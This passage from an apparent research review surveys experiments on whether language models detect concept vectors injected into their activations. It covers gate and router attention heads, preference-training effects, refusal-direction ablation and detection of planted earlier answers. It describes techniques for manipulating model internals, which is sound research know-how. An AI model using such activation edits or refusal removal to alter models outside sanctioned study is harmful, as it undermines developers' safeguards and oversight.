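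This is strong evidence against a general bias towards yes in Gemma, but it doesn't show whether the model detects injections specifically. A feature that responds to geological terms would presumably also respond to a prompt about granite. Researchers could run the prompts from Singh and colleagues, who tested the same model, and check whether the same gates become less active. If they do, the circuit responds to unusual emphasis on a concept, whatever caused it. If the gates stay active and the model still reports an injection, it must reach that answer through another mechanism.

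### Training that brings out the ability

Macar and colleagues also found that the ability appears during direct preference optimisation, a stage of training in which the model sees a better and a worse answer to each question and learns to favour the better one. They tested OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers released a version from each stage. After the previous stage, supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate good answers, it reported injections 11.5 percentage points less often on injected trials than on untouched ones. After preference optimisation, it reported them 9.8 points more often on injected trials, with almost no false alarms.

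To find out why, Macar and colleagues trained the earlier version in several ways on the same kind of data. Standard preference training produced an advantage of 14.4 points. Imitating only the better answers produced a disadvantage of 13.5 points, and shuffling which answer was labeled better produced almost no difference. Comparing answers therefore seems to matter, although the researchers don't know how it produces the gates. None of the training subjects they tried was essential, so it seems unlikely that the model learned the ability from examples of AI systems discussing their thoughts. The ability was still weak, and the released model with preference training both detected and named only 3.5% of injected concepts.

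Other changes increased detection much more. When the researchers removed the direction in Gemma's activations that leads it to refuse requests, detection of weaker injections rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. They also trained a single fixed vector on 400 concepts and added it to the activations at one layer on every trial. On 100 new concepts, it raised detection by 74.7 percentage points without any false alarms.

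Macar and colleagues conclude that the model has an ability it rarely shows. A single constant vector has little room to encode a new procedure, which supports their conclusion. But the vector's training rewarded the sentence "Yes, I detect an injected thought", and the model relied less on the gates when the vector was in place. Singh and colleagues avoid models trained for the task because training may install a mechanism for that task alone. The 75 points therefore show that Gemma's activations contain enough information to detect most injections, but are less informative about what the unmodified model does when it says yes or no.

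### Finding one altered word among ten

In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (September 2026), Zou, Sun and colleagues combined an analysis of the mechanism with a test that a model can't pass just by being biased towards yes. They showed a model ten words with labels such as 0 to 9, and either injected a concept at one of the words or left all ten unchanged. The model had to give the label of the altered word or answer "none". They scored only the first token of the answer, so the model couldn't draw on anything it had already written.

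| Model | Found the altered word | Correctly said "none" | Said "none" after an injection | Same, with gate heads reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% | 38% | 82% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44% | 63% | 25% | 61% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66% | 88% | 24% | 81% |

These are averages over six kinds of labels. A model that picked a word at random would find the altered one 10% of the time. Llama's false alarms are a serious weakness. With digits in shuffled order, it correctly said "none" on only 13% of untouched trials. The success rates are near the top of what these models can do, because Zou and colleagues chose the best layer and strength for each model and kept the 300 concepts that worked best.

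They traced the answers to attention heads, the units within each layer that carry out attention. In each model, they selected 32 "gate heads" in the middle layers that affect whether the model reports a word. Resetting these heads to their undisturbed values made the models say "none" on most injected trials, as the last column shows. One or two "router heads" in a later layer affect which word the model names. When they combined gate heads from an injection at one word with router heads from an injection at another, the models named the second word on 38% to 40% of trials and the first on 3% to 5%.

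Macar and colleagues had found no individual attention head that mattered much. The difference may come from the task, because identifying the word where the change happened requires carrying information from that word to the end of the prompt, which only attention can do.

Zou and colleagues argue that their models don't respond to just any anomaly. Random vectors of the same size produced no more reports than untouched trials. When one of the words was replaced with the concept word, without an injection, the models picked it out at most 11% of the time. This second control is weaker evidence because the instructions asked about changes to the model's internal state, so a model that noticed an odd word would have been right not to report it. Random vectors may also fade without much effect on later processing, and if so, even a general anomaly detector would miss them. Lindsey found that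 Opus 4.1 detected strong random vectors in 9 of 100 trials, so at least one model can sometimes detect them.

The results could also mean that the models noticed a garbled input rather than a thought. The injections that worked best were in the lowest layers, where the activations mostly reflect the word itself. Adding a vector there is close to feeding the model a garbled word that no text could contain. Noticing it would still require information that isn't in the text. This explanation doesn't apply to the injections in Gemma-3-27B and Opus 4.1, which were in the middle or later layers.

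### What the two sides disagree about

Some of the disagreement is about facts that further experiments could settle. Researchers don't yet know how selective the detectors are. Obsessive prompts trigger false reports, but a stray "Bread." doesn't, and vectors that represent concepts work far better than random ones. A proper comparison would use prompts and injections that change the activations by the same amount, and test both on the same model. It's also unclear how far results from open models apply to Claude, since outsiders can't inject vectors into it.

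Other disagreements are about what counts as introspection, and would remain even if everyone accepted the same account of the circuit. Zou and colleagues adopt Lindsey's four criteria and argue that noticing an internal change can meet them, which would make anomaly detection a possible first step of introspection. Lederman and Mahowald also count detecting a change as introspection, even when the model can't identify its content. Singh and colleagues require a state that represents something about another state, and they acknowledge that the researchers they criticise don't claim this.

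Zou and colleagues believe that their gate heads are indirect evidence of metacognitive representation, one of Lindsey's criteria. They argue that the model doesn't translate the disturbance directly into a label, because it can have information about the position and still answer "none". That seems right, but a simple rule could also work in two steps. It could check whether the total disturbance passed a threshold and, if so, name the word that attracted the most attention. The rule wouldn't represent any state as the model's own. In the experiments with injected thoughts, researchers also mostly ask a question and record the reply, so the results don't show whether a model uses the signal for anything else, such as hedging an answer. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without mentioning injections, 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had noticed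 the concept.

### From a present disturbance to a past choice

In Lindsey's test, the disturbance continues while the model answers, so the model can succeed without memory. In later versions, Lederman and Mahowald stopped the disturbance before the reply, and Zou and colleagues altered a single earlier word. Both versions required the models to rely on states they had computed earlier, which the text alone would not have produced. Reading a stored trace of a choice would require the same ability.

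But the traces in these experiments are very large. Zou and colleagues' injections were three to six times as large as the activations they altered. A model that leans 60/40 towards A is in a normal state, and so is one that leans 60/40 towards B, so even a perfect detector for unusual states would not react to either. It might react if someone planted an answer that the model had strongly leaned against, but it might also react to a strange sentence in the user's message.

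The detector also can't identify what a model chose, only that something is unusual. Zou and colleagues' models often located the disturbance, but its location could at most indicate which of several earlier answers might be unreliable.

Lindsey's results suggest that the two abilities are separate, since detecting injected thoughts worked best at a different layer from making Opus 4.1 accept a planted word. Researchers have so far traced circuits only for the injected-thought test and its variants. Nobody has yet shown that a model uses these circuits to decide whether an earlier answer was its own.
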